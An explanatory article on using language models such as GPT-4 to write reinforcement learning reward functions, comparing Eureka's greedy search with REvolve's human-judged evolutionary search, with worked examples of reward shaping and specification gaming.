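# Using language models to write reward functions: Eureka, REvolve and tree-search reward design compared

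## What does it mean for a language model to write a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score. The score comes from a reward function, which is code that gives the agent a number at each step. Engineers use reinforcement learning for tasks such as making robots walk, grasp and balance. The reward function is often the hard part, because the agent learns whatever behavior the function rewards, including behavior nobody meant to reward.

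Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write reward functions. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator, then writes a candidate reward as a short program. An ordinary learning algorithm trains an agent with that reward, and the model revises the program based on what the agent learned to do. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 in this way and beat expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. A main difference among the many later variants is which earlier attempts they keep and build on.

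### Rewards, returns and fitness

At each step, the agent receives the state of its world (for a robot arm, perhaps its joint angles and the position of a button) and chooses an action, such as a set of motor commands. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards slightly by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number such as 0.99. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, and the rewards are the only information the learning algorithm has about what the task is for.

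The most direct reward for pressing a button is 1 when the button goes down and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, which makes it hard to learn from. An untrained robot arm moves more or less at random, so it may go through thousands of episodes without touching the button, and rewards that are all zero don't show which movements were better than others. Designers therefore usually write a dense reward, which gives some reward for signs of progress at nearly every step. Researchers call this reward shaping.

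A dense reward adds a second measure of the agent. The agent trains on the reward, but the designer judges the finished policy by its fitness, such as the share of episodes in which the button goes down. A policy can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, as a small invented example shows.

### An arm that hovers

A robot arm has 500 steps in which to press a button. Its designer pays for closeness as well as for pressing:

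```python
def compute_reward(fingertip_pos, button_pos, start_distance, pressed):
    distance = norm(fingertip_pos - button_pos)
    closeness = max(0.0, 1.0 - distance / start_distance)  # up to 1 per step
    press_bonus = 100.0 if pressed else 0.0                # a press ends the episode
    return closeness + press_bonus
```

This reward function has two components, closeness to the button and a bonus for pressing it. An arm that moves up to the button in the first few steps and hovers there until the episode ends receives nearly 1 per step, or about 500 in total. An arm that presses the button at step 50 receives only about 150, made up of 50 for closeness and 100 for the press, because pressing ends the episode. Training favours the larger return, so the agent learns to hover, and its fitness is zero. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, and DeepMind (2020) attributes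 it to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm.

A bigger bonus for pressing would still reward delay. If pressing earns 1,000, then pressing at step 50 earns about 1,050 in total, which is more than hovering earns. But the arm still earns 1 for every step it waits, so an agent whose state includes the time remaining does best by hovering for 499 steps and pressing on the last one.

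It works better to change what the closeness term pays for. Suppose the function pays for the *increase* in closeness since the previous step. The whole approach is then worth 1 in total, however long the arm lingers. Suppose it also takes off 0.1 per step, so that delay costs something. The approximate returns are:

| Reward function | Hover for 500 steps | Press at step 50 | Press at step 500 |
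|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, plus 100 for pressing | 500 | 150 | 600 |
| Closeness, plus 1,000 for pressing | 500 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Increase in closeness, minus 0.1 per step, plus 100 for pressing | −49 | 96 | 51 |

Only the last row ranks the three behaviours as the designer would. The edit is tiny, and someone who had watched the arm hover could have found it quickly, though they might well have missed the problem if they had only read the code.

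### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the gap between reward and fitness into a formal problem. An agent enters an environment drawn from some set and learns there under a reward function R. A fitness function F turns the history of everything the agent did into a single number. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness. Later work on language models mostly uses a narrower version, in which F judges the trained policy instead of the whole history of learning. If A(R) is the policy that a training algorithm A produces under R, the problem is to

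find the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)).

R does not have to resemble F, and in experiments by Singh and colleagues the best R did not. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each with four values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Many beat every reward based only on fitness. The best one gave a penalty of 0.01 for each step on which the agent was only hungry and 0.05 for each step on which it was also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had some such extra penalty for thirst, and performance peaked sharply when the extra penalty was 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent from being thirsty far more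 of the time, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agent ate too rarely.

The formula includes the training algorithm because different learners can learn different behavior from the same reward. The sums for the hovering arm left out discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, the original reward gives a discounted return of about 20 for an arm that hovers and about 26 for one that presses at step 50, so the arm would have learned to press despite the faulty code. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of dependence is common.

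Singh and colleagues could search exhaustively because their grid was small and their reward was four numbers. On a robot task, finding F(A(R)) for a single R means training a policy, often for a million simulated steps or more, and then measuring what it does. The designer can't use a gradient to adjust the coefficients, because a long and partly random training run lies between the coefficients and the fitness, and fitness is often just a count of successes. Adding a new term to the program isn't a small change in a number, so a gradient wouldn't cover it anyway. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses human judgments of fitness, so it has no fitness formula to differentiate. The designer therefore has to search by trying a reward, training a policy on it, and using the result to decide what to try next.

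### How people do it by hand

For most of the field's history, researchers searched for reward functions by hand. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes the process. A practitioner who wants a simulated humanoid to run starts with a simple reward, such as distance travelled, trains a policy, and finds that the humanoid flails its arms or rolls along the ground. The practitioner then adds a term for energy use or an upright torso, adjusts the weights between terms, trains again, and repeats this until the behaviour is acceptable.

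Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% consider the rewards they design suboptimal, but this figure is less reliable because no whole number of people out of 24 comes to 89%. In the survey's own tally, 4 of the 24 said they had seen no suboptimal behaviour after training, which would leave 83% who had. Seven said they had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward. The sample is small, but by either figure most practitioners get disappointing results.

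Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design rewards for a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid, which is probably the more informative result. In 53% of cases the final reward failed to encode the task, because the policy that maximised it was wrong in at least some layouts of food and water. The usual cause was the same mistake that produced the hovering arm. Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good each one seemed and assigned numbers to match, without considering what those numbers would add up to over an episode. One participant judged that being hungry but not thirsty was a fairly good state and gave it a reward of 0.3 per step. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink until the episode ends.

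### From tuning weights to writing code

Researchers automated the search for reward functions before they used language models for it. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) used genetic programming, which creates new small programs by altering and recombining the more successful ones, to find reward functions that were easier for agents to learn from than the task's natural reward.

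AutoRL, a system by Faust and colleagues, kept the terms of an existing reward and searched over their weights. Each search took a lot of computation, training up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, each under different weights. A statistical model of the results so far was used to choose which weights to try next. On the hardest of four simulated bodies, a humanoid that had to travel as far as possible, this improved on tuning the learning algorithm's settings by 489% with one of the two algorithms tested and by 64% with the other. The search could only reweight terms that someone had already written, so it could make a torso term count for more but could not add one that was missing.

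Language models can write new terms, though one of the first systems to use them held back from this. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, at Google DeepMind, had GPT-4 work from a fixed menu. Their reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each rᵢ measures how far a quantity, such as the height of a robot's body, is from its target ψᵢ; nᵢ turns the difference into a penalty, and wᵢ is its weight. GPT-4 first filled in a template that described the motion in English, then, given a second prompt, turned the description into code that set the weights and targets. The researchers wrote the measurements themselves and trained no policy. A planner recalculated the robot's next movements at each moment, so a user could type an instruction, see the result at once, and correct it in words.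 The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a four-legged robot and a dexterous hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 called ready-made movement skills.

The fixed menu limits this design. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the design's prompt to ManiSkill2, a standard set of manipulation tasks, and it worked on only two of them. The others involved objects such as an office chair, whose surface the simulator represents as a cloud of points, and the menu had no term for point clouds.

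Text2Reward let GPT-4 write any reward function rather than choose from a fixed menu. GPT-4 received the instruction, a compact description of the environment as Python classes, a list of useful mathematical functions and, in some runs, a worked example from another task. The system executed the code and sent error messages back to the model for correction, which cut the rate of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards. Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithm for the expert rewards and kept the same settings for the generated ones, so the comparison if anything favours the experts. On six locomotion tasks with no expert reward, such as a backflip for a one-legged hopper, success rates ranged from 94% to 100%, as judged by the authors from videos.

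Text2Reward relied on a person to guide revisions by watching a video of the trained policy and commenting in ordinary language. When a four-legged "ant" that was supposed to lie down did so the wrong way up, a comment about its torso led to a new reward and a correct policy. When the task was to stack one cube on another with a robot arm, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly one, but only if the first draft had been written with the help of a worked example. Weaker first drafts improved much less. This dependence on the first draft is a problem because, as Hazra and colleagues point out, the method produces one reward per round and compares it only with the previous one.

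*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, shows how much a single draft depends on luck. In one run, a language model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight ran without errors, and the researchers trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

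### The common loop

Most later systems therefore generate several candidates and let training sort them out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a loop that fits nearly all of them:

1. The language model proposes one or more candidate rewards from the task description and information about the environment, often its source code. If the task ships with a hand-written reward, the reference reward, the system hides it from the model.
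2. The system checks the candidates. At a minimum it runs the code to catch errors. Some methods also test whether a candidate scores recorded successes above recorded failures, since a candidate that fails such a test is not worth a training run.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains at least one policy under each surviving candidate. Nearly all of the computing cost that the reward design problem implies falls here.
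4. Something judges the policies. It may be a written measure such as success rate, a person, or another model that looks at images of the behaviour.
5. The system selects the candidate or candidates to build on.
6. The language model revises them, using what the judging and the training records revealed, and the loop starts again.

In the button-press run, the system kept the 89% candidate and dropped the other seven. It then gave the language model figures on how each component of the winning reward (for reaching, pressing and staying centred) had changed during training, and the model used them to write the next version. Eureka uses this method, which is a greedy search. REvolve keeps a population of candidates, including some that are not the best, and makes new ones by altering one or combining two. RF-Agent, a system from 2025, stores every candidate as a node in a tree and can return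 to an old one that had looked unpromising.

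## How does Eureka search by keeping only the best candidate?

Eureka runs the common loop for five rounds of 16 candidates each. GPT-4 starts with only a short English description of the task (for one robot, "To make the ant run forward as fast as possible"), part of the simulator's source code, and general advice on writing rewards that is the same for every task. In each later round, GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of the previous round's best candidate. Eureka then returns the best reward it has found across all rounds. Ma and colleagues published the method in October 2023, and later systems commonly use it as a baseline.

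### What the language model receives

The source code matters because a reward function can only use variables that the simulator makes available. For a robot hand, GPT-4 can see from the code that the position of each fingertip and the orientation of the object are available, and what those variables are called. A script extracts only the part of the code that computes the agent's observations. This keeps the prompt short enough for the model and hides the reference reward and the simulator's inner workings. The same script works for every task, whereas the fixed menu of Yu and colleagues required someone to write a new template for each robot.

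The prompt's general advice is mostly about format. GPT-4 must return the total reward and each of its components, because Eureka later tracks the components individually. The advice also includes the suggestion to pass a component through an exponential function to keep it in a sensible range. Each such function has a constant called a temperature, which sets how sharply the component responds to changes in the state.

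Ma and colleagues checked that Eureka does not depend on tidy code by running it on a humanoid in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where the state is a list of 376 numbers with a comment explaining each one. They changed only a formatting tip in the prompt. The humanoid reached a speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward, compared with 5.92 with the official human-written reward.

### Why it draws 16 samples at a time

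A first draft from GPT-4 often fails to run. Eureka deals with this by sampling 16 programs per round, whereas Text2Reward sends error messages back to the model for correction. If each sample fails independently with probability p, all 16 fail with probability p¹⁶. When p is 0.9, this is about 0.185, so more than four rounds in five still produce at least one program that runs. When p is 0.5, all 16 fail only about once in 65,000 rounds. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

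The batch also gives Eureka several candidates to choose from. Policies can learn very different things from rewards that run without errors, as they did from the eight button-press rewards, so Eureka tests each candidate by training a policy on it. It does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training one policy per candidate is practical because the main simulator, IsaacGym, runs on graphics processors and can speed up policy learning by up to a thousand times.

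Each search has five rounds of 16 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task and kept the best result. They therefore trained 400 policies per task (5 × 5 × 16), or slightly fewer, since a program that crashes never reaches training. A human designer working by trial and error would be unlikely to train that many. A single search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

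### Reward reflection

The language model can't work out much about what to change from fitness alone. A 10% success rate, for example, could result from a reward component that is too weak, too strong, or impossible for the learner to improve. Eureka therefore writes a text summary of the training run, called a reward reflection. It lists the value of every reward component, the fitness and the episode length at about ten points during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum of each.

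The prompt also explains how to read these figures. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a component barely changes during training, the learner cannot optimise it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it.

A search on the humanoid running task shows how this works. In the second round, the winning reward had two components:

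- exp(forward speed), which grew from about 1 to 204 during training;
- exp(torso height), which stayed between 3.25 and 3.31.

By the end, the speed component was about 60 times the size of the posture component, so the agent had almost no incentive to improve its posture. GPT-4 identified the posture values as nearly constant. It divided speed by 5 and torso height by 10 inside their exponentials, and added a penalty for energy use. At the same speed and height, the speed component would now be worth about 2.9 and the posture component about 1.1. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The edit stopped speed from dominating the reward, but dividing height by 10 made the posture component even less sensitive to height than before.

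The reflection describes training only in numbers, so GPT-4 can read that the torso stayed at a certain height but never sees how the humanoid moves. *RDA* (2026) treats this as Eureka's main limitation and describes a system that also examines recordings of the policy.

### How one reward changed

Ma and colleagues use a reward for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation to illustrate the kinds of edit GPT-4 makes. The table simplifies the code. In it, *error* is the mismatch between the object's orientation and the target, *distance* is the gap between the object and the nearest fingertip, and *speed* is how fast the object spins.

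| Component | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20 × error) | exp(−30 × error) |
| Fingertips | distance | exp(−10 × distance), limited to between 0 and 1 |
| Spin penalty | none | exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) if speed is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + fingertips | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × fingertips − 0.2 × spin penalty |

The first change adjusts a temperature. At an error of 0.1, this lowers the rotation component of the reward from about 0.14 to about 0.05, so the agent has to get closer to the target to receive much reward from it.

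The second change gives a component a new functional form and fixes a mistake. The first draft added the distance itself to the reward, so the hand got a higher reward for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revised version increases the reward as the fingers get closer.

The third change adds a component meant to discourage fast spinning, but GPT-4 seems to have made a mistake in it. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold of 0.5 but shrinks to less than 0.01 at a speed of 1.5, so the agent receives a much smaller penalty when the object spins fast than when it turns slightly too fast.

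The same faulty penalty appears in a full record of one search on this task, which uses a simulated five-fingered hand called the Shadow Hand. The first round's winner had only a rotation component and scored 9.29 consecutive successes. GPT-4 proposed penalizing large angular velocities but again wrote a penalty that fades as speed increases, and the score rose to 10.43. That rise may be luck. When Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka for *RF-Agent* and trained its final Shadow Hand reward five times, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1, so two single runs could easily differ by 1.14 by chance.

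Eureka can work even when GPT-4's reasoning is wrong, because a revision survives only if its policy outscores those from the other 15. Neither example therefore shows that the method is broken, but this also means that GPT-4's explanations for its edits are poor evidence of why a reward works.

### What the search forgets

At the end of each round, Eureka drops 15 of the 16 candidates and trims the conversation with GPT-4 so that only the latest winner and its reflection remain. Ma and colleagues call this Markovian, meaning that the next step depends only on the current state.

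Eureka always builds the next round on the winner of the previous round, even when an earlier winner was better. Suppose the best success rates in the first three rounds are 40%, 70% and 55%. GPT-4 then revises the 55% reward in the fourth round. Eureka never includes the 70% reward in GPT-4's prompt again, but it saves that reward and returns it if no later one beats it.

This could happen fairly often. If each revision has a one in ten chance of beating its parent, a round of 16 produces no improvement about 18.5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for faulty code. Over four rounds of revision, the chance that at least one produces no improvement is about 56%. The one in ten is only an assumption, and improving a reward probably gets harder as the reward gets better. Training noise adds to the problem, because Eureka judges each candidate on one training run and may pick one that scored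 well by luck.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, tested a similar approach. Their system keeps a pool of the five best rewards from all rounds. When they let it refer only to the best reward of the previous round, the search became much less stable on the two tasks they tried. This shows that the restriction can make a search less stable, but not how much it affects Eureka, because the rest of their system is different.

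Eureka guards against bad choices mainly by running the search five times. A search that keeps a poor candidate in its second round may never recover, but the other four start from fresh drafts. Ma and colleagues describe the procedure as evolutionary search. Hazra and colleagues reject that label because Eureka keeps no population and never combines two rewards.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks come with IsaacGym and range from balancing a pole on a cart to running and turning objects in one hand. The other 20, from the Bi-DexHands benchmark, need two robot hands to work together on tasks such as pouring from a kettle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. For each task, they compared Eureka's reward with the human-written reference reward and with a sparse reward identical to the fitness measure.

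Fitness means something different on each IsaacGym task (a speed on one, a distance on another), so Ma and colleagues put the results on a common scale. The human-normalised score is

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

where each term is the fitness of the policies trained under that reward. A score of 0 means that the method did no better than the sparse reward, and 1 means that it did as well as the human reward.

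The scale exaggerates differences when the human reward is barely better than the sparse one. In the rerun by Gao and colleagues, the human reward for opening a cabinet succeeded 11% of the time and the sparse reward 4%. The denominator is therefore 0.07, so a reward that succeeds half the time scores more than 6. One of Eureka's rewards for the cabinet scored 11.98 in the original experiments. To stop such cases from dominating the average, Ma and colleagues first limited every task's score to between 0 and 3.

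The main results with GPT-4 were:

- Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine IsaacGym tasks.
- It matched or beat the human reward on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks.
- Across all 29 tasks, the average gain over the human reward was 52%, after limiting the scores.

The paper's headline figure of 83% seems to count ties as wins, because it equals 24 of 29 tasks, the number on which Eureka matched or beat the human reward. In the 52% average, the upper limit keeps the cabinet task from inflating the result, but the lower limit hides how far Eureka fell short on any task where it did worse than the sparse reward.

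Eureka also did better than the fixed-menu method of Yu and colleagues, even though Ma and colleagues built the menus from pieces of the human rewards where they could. The two methods were comparable on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but the menu method did much worse on the complex tasks. It was already behind on those after Eureka's first round, before any revision, when each method had produced 16 rewards. Part of Eureka's advantage therefore comes from being free to write any formula.

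Eureka's results also depend on the language model. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, scores fell, but the generated rewards still matched or beat the human ones on most IsaacGym tasks. Others later reran Eureka on six or seven IsaacGym tasks, each with 80 candidates. Gao and colleagues reported average human-normalised scores of 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o, while Chang and colleagues reported 1.46 with Qwen3-Max.

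### Which parts of the method matter

Ma and colleagues ran two experiments that each removed a part of Eureka.

In one experiment, Eureka cut the reward reflection down to the fitness figures, so GPT-4 received the policy's score but no information about each reward component. The average human-normalised score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses for robots with many joints. This makes sense because rewards for complex robots tend to have more components that can be out of balance. However, the 28.6% is based on an average over the five restarts, while the main results use the best of the five. A weaker search can still find a good reward in one of five restarts, so removing reflection might lower the score of the reward that Eureka finally returns by less than 28.6%.

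In the other experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether revision helps. They compared the best of 32 first drafts with the result of two rounds of 16, and the two rounds did better on both benchmarks. They conclude that revision is indispensable, but the experiment shows only that a second round beats 16 more first drafts. It doesn't show whether five rounds beat 80 first drafts, or whether it would be better to use the 400 policies on fewer restarts and longer searches. Still, the average performance of the best reward so far kept rising over the five rounds, from below the human level to above it.

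### Rewards unlike the human ones

GPT-4 might have reproduced the benchmarks' own rewards from its training data. Ma and colleagues think this is unlikely, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when that data ends. Their argument does not apply to reruns with newer models, whose training data may well include both benchmarks and the Eureka paper.

The Eureka paper also measures how closely its rewards match the human ones, by computing both rewards for the states that an agent passed through while training under a Eureka reward and then correlating them. Most Eureka rewards that beat the human ones were only weakly correlated with them, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few correlations were negative, including −0.30 for the cabinet reward that scored 11.98 and −0.26 for a Shadow Hand reward that scored 1.45.

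So Eureka was not copying. Ma and colleagues go further and suggest that it discovers new principles of reward design that may run counter to human intuition. The code for these two rewards is mixed evidence for this claim.

The cabinet reward includes a term for pulling the drawer open, exp(20 × opening), which is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 at the point that counts as success. The two components for reaching and grasping the handle can add at most 1 each, so the opening term dominates the reward as the drawer opens. An expert might hesitate to weight one term so heavily, but the result is close to what the fitness function measures.

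The Shadow Hand reward looks more like an accident. It compares the object's orientation with the target using a number between −1 and 1, where both −1 and 1 mean a perfect match and 0 means that the object is half a turn away. However, a comment in the code gives the range as 0 to 1. As a result, the rotation component is about 1.65 for a perfect match at −1 but only 1 for a perfect match at 1, no more than for an object half a turn away. The policy trained with this reward still beat the one trained with the human reward. When a reward has a low correlation with human rewards, one therefore has to read the code to find out whether the difference is an insight.

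### Starting from a human reward

Eureka can also improve a reward that a person has already written. The human reward replaces the first round's winner, Eureka trains a policy under it and writes the reflection, and the search continues as usual. Ma and colleagues tested this on a selection of two-handed tasks, including some where the human reward was good and some where it was poor. On every task they selected, the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka starting from scratch.

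In the kettle task, rebalancing the reward raised the success rate from 11% to 91% in one step. One hand must hold a kettle and the other a bucket, and together they must bring the spout to the bucket. The human-written reward subtracted the distances between the fingers and the two handles, and added a bonus for bringing the spout near the bucket. In training, the finger distances averaged about 0.4 and 0.9, while the bonus averaged 0.03. GPT-4 read these averages in the reflection, compressed the finger distances and multiplied the bonus by five.

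In another task, where one hand throws an object to the other, a single edit raised success from 33% to 64%. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to the object's rotation and leave the distance component alone, but the new code halved the weight on rotation inside the exponential and raised the weight on distance by a quarter. This probably helped, because the fitness function for this task checks only whether the object ends up in the right place, not its rotation.

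Ma and colleagues suggest from these results that human designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. The kettle example fits this, since the revised reward uses exactly the same variables. If they are right, an easy way to use the method is to write a rough reward by hand and let the search correct the proportions.

### Pen spinning

The best-known result is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen around its fingers. In the main trick, the pen spins parallel to the palm, much like the human "finger pass". Ma and colleagues also trained the hand to spin the pen around other axes. They believe they were the first to train a simulated hand to spin a pen quickly.

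They built the task from the Shadow Hand task described above by replacing the cube with a pen, without changing the physics. Training took two stages, an approach called curriculum learning, in which an agent learns an easier task before a harder one:

1. Eureka searched for a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and a policy trained under the best reward until it could do this.
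2. The same policy continued training under the same reward, but the targets now followed a fixed sequence that traced out a spin. Each time the pen reached one target, the next one appeared, and the sequence repeated until the episode ended.

The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy with only the first stage of training could not complete a single cycle, and neither could one trained on the spinning sequence from scratch.

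All three policies used the Eureka reward, so this comparison shows that the curriculum was necessary but not how much the reward contributed. Measuring that would require training a policy on a hand-written reward with the same curriculum. People chose the curriculum's two stages and its sequence of targets. Eureka's reward was still good enough for the curriculum to work, which is impressive for such a fast task and a hand with 20 controls.

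### How fair was the comparison?

Eureka picks the winner of each round by its fitness, and Ma and colleagues use the same measure to evaluate the final winner. This fits the reward design problem, but it gives Eureka an advantage over the human designers, who may have wanted things that the fitness function leaves out. In the throwing task, the human reward gave credit for getting the object's rotation right and the fitness function did not, so a reward that dropped rotation would count as an improvement.

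Eureka also chose among as many as 400 rewards, and a human designer with the same training budget might have improved on the benchmark's reward too. The human-written reward for one block-pushing task still contains several formulas that its author tried and disabled, so some searching went into the human rewards too, though probably far less.

The learning algorithm's settings, by contrast, favored the human rewards. The benchmarks' PPO settings had been tuned for each task to work well with those rewards, and Ma and colleagues used them unchanged. Eureka's rewards, like Text2Reward's, therefore had to work with settings tuned for the human rewards. Ma and colleagues suspect that this is why training under Eureka's rewards was less smooth on the two-handed tasks. Eureka's lead might have been larger if the settings had been tuned for each reward.

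After the search, Eureka trained five new policies under the winning reward and averaged their scores, so that one lucky run could not inflate the result. It evaluated the human rewards the same way. These repeats measure how much training varies under one fixed reward, but not how much the search varies. Running the whole search again on the same task would produce a different winning reward, and the five repeats do not indicate how good it would be. That uncertainty is probably more important for someone with the budget for only one search of 80 candidates, because the published scores come from the best of five searches.

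## How does REvolve evolve many rewards under human judgement?

REvolve keeps a database of rewards, while Eureka keeps only the best one, and people judge REvolve's trained policies by watching videos. Hazra and colleagues, at Örebro University in Sweden, released the first version in June 2024 for simulated driving. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 added a running humanoid and a robot hand, and ran for seven generations instead of five. GPT-4 writes the rewards, as in Eureka. REvolve's changes to Eureka address two objections that Hazra and colleagues raise, one about Eureka's search and one about its fitness function.

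### Two objections to Eureka

The first objection is that greedy search discards useful work. Suppose one of the 16 candidates for a driving task has an excellent component for smooth steering but a badly scaled component for speed. Its policy performs worse than the best candidate's, so the search discards the whole reward, including the steering component. Greedy search can also converge too early, refining one approach and never reaching a better one that would have started from a weaker-looking candidate. A database helps with both problems because REvolve can go back to any reward it has kept.

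The second objection to Eureka is that someone has to write a fitness function. Hazra and colleagues argue that nobody can fully write down what makes driving good, and that anyone who could write a good fitness function could write a good reward almost as easily. In REvolve, people therefore compare two drives and choose the one they prefer.

### Is fitness as hard to write as reward?

The second objection is too strong as a general claim, because recognising success is often much easier than rewarding progress towards it. The fitness function for the button-pressing arm only checks whether the button went down, while writing a reward that taught the arm to press promptly took several attempts and some arithmetic. Eureka's cabinet task is a real example. Its fitness function only checks whether the drawer is open far enough, yet policies trained on the human-written reward rarely opened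 it.

A fitness function also needs to do less than a reward. It only has to rank finished policies, whereas a reward has to reflect small improvements in an untrained agent's first movements.

The objection is more convincing when no single event marks success. A car can reach its destination without a collision and still brake hard at every corner. But the driving experiments suggest that a rough measure can work well here too. For comparison, Hazra and colleagues built an automatic version of REvolve that uses a written fitness function based on collisions, speed and distance covered. It found a reward that scored 0.81 on this measure, compared with 0.65 for an expert-designed reward whose weights came from an exhaustive search. The automatic version had an advantage because it selected its rewards on the same measure. However, human evaluators also ranked its driving above that of a version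 of Eureka guided by human feedback.

So a fairly crude formula was enough to find a reward that people approved of, even though the task was chosen because good driving is hard to put into a formula. The part of the objection that still holds is that a written measure covers only what its author thought to include. If the author left out steering, the measure can't penalise jerky steering, but a person watching the video may notice it.

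### How a generation works

REvolve follows these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards. REvolve trains a policy under each one, collects human judgements of the policies, and assigns each reward at random to one of 13 sub-populations.
2. For each of 16 new rewards, REvolve chooses between mutation and crossover with equal probability. Mutation changes one component of one parent, and crossover combines components from two parents.
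3. It picks a sub-population at random, favouring those with a higher mean fitness. It then picks one or two parents from that sub-population, favouring the fitter members.
4. GPT-4 writes the new reward, and REvolve trains a policy under it.
5. Human evaluators judge the new policies.
6. A new reward joins its parents' sub-population if its fitness is at or above the sub-population's mean. Otherwise REvolve drops it.
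7. From time to time, some rewards migrate from one sub-population to another.

REvolve repeats steps 2 to 7 until the last generation, or until a policy matches human driving. It then returns the fittest policy in the database. Seven generations of 16 policies make 112 in total, and each took about 50 hours to train in the driving experiments.

Researchers in evolutionary computing call this an island model. Separate sub-populations can develop in different directions, and migration spreads good rewards between them before any sub-population stops improving. Under the admission rule, a new member never lowers a sub-population's mean. Hazra and colleagues chose the mean over the maximum to keep the sub-populations diverse, since a reward can enter without being the best in its sub-population.

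REvolve still wastes some training, because it discards any new reward that falls below the mean, along with its training run. But it keeps all 16 first drafts, and later rewards only have to beat that mean.

### One mutation and one crossover

For both operations, GPT-4 receives the parents' code, their fitness scores and the evaluators' comments. It also receives data on how each reward component changed during training, much as in Eureka's reward reflection. The mutation prompt repeats Eureka's advice on components that barely change.

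In one driving example, the evaluators approved of the car's lane keeping, speed, turns and avoidance of collisions, but not of its steering, which was not smooth enough. GPT-4 therefore mutated the steering component. If s is the standard deviation of the car's recent steering actions and T is a temperature, the change was

exp(−T × s / 0.1) → exp(−T × (s / 0.1)²).

With T set to 1, a small variation of 0.05 now earns 0.78 instead of 0.61, while a large variation of 0.2 earns 0.02 instead of 0.14. The two formulas agree at 0.1. According to GPT-4's explanation, the change was meant to tolerate minor corrections and penalise erratic steering more heavily, and this time the code matches the explanation.

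Hazra and colleagues illustrate crossover with two other driving rewards, simplified here:

| Component | First parent | Second parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | exp(−T × gap from target speed) | a different function of the gap | from the first parent |
| Collision | −1 | −100 | from the second parent |
| Clear road ahead | exp(−T × shortfall below 20 metres) | exp(distance / 20T) − 1 | from the first parent |

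All three rewards add up their components before limiting the total to between −1 and 1, so a collision penalty of −100 has a different effect from a penalty of −1. Under the first parent, a car that crashes at exactly the target speed gets −1 for the collision and 1 for its speed, or about zero in total. Under the child, the −100 penalty outweighs the speed reward, so the same crash gets −1 in total. The crossover therefore fixes a fault in the first parent while keeping that parent's other components.

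### What can 13 sub-populations do with 16 rewards?

Thirteen sub-populations are a lot for such a small search. If each of the 16 first drafts goes to a random sub-population, on average between three and four sub-populations will be empty and about five will have only one member. Crossover needs two parents from the same sub-population, so at the start it is possible in only four or five of them. The pseudocode released in June 2024 has no rule for sub-populations that are too small for crossover.

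The admission rule also works differently in a group of one. The mean is then the fitness of the only member, so a new reward has to match or beat its own parent, a test Eureka doesn't have. At first, many of REvolve's sub-populations are therefore closer to separate greedy searches than to breeding populations. This could still be useful because it keeps several approaches going at once, but the benefit would come more from searching in parallel than from recombining rewards.

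The sub-populations can't grow much, either. If the 112 rewards were spread evenly, each sub-population would receive fewer than nine over the whole search, including rewards that fail the admission test.

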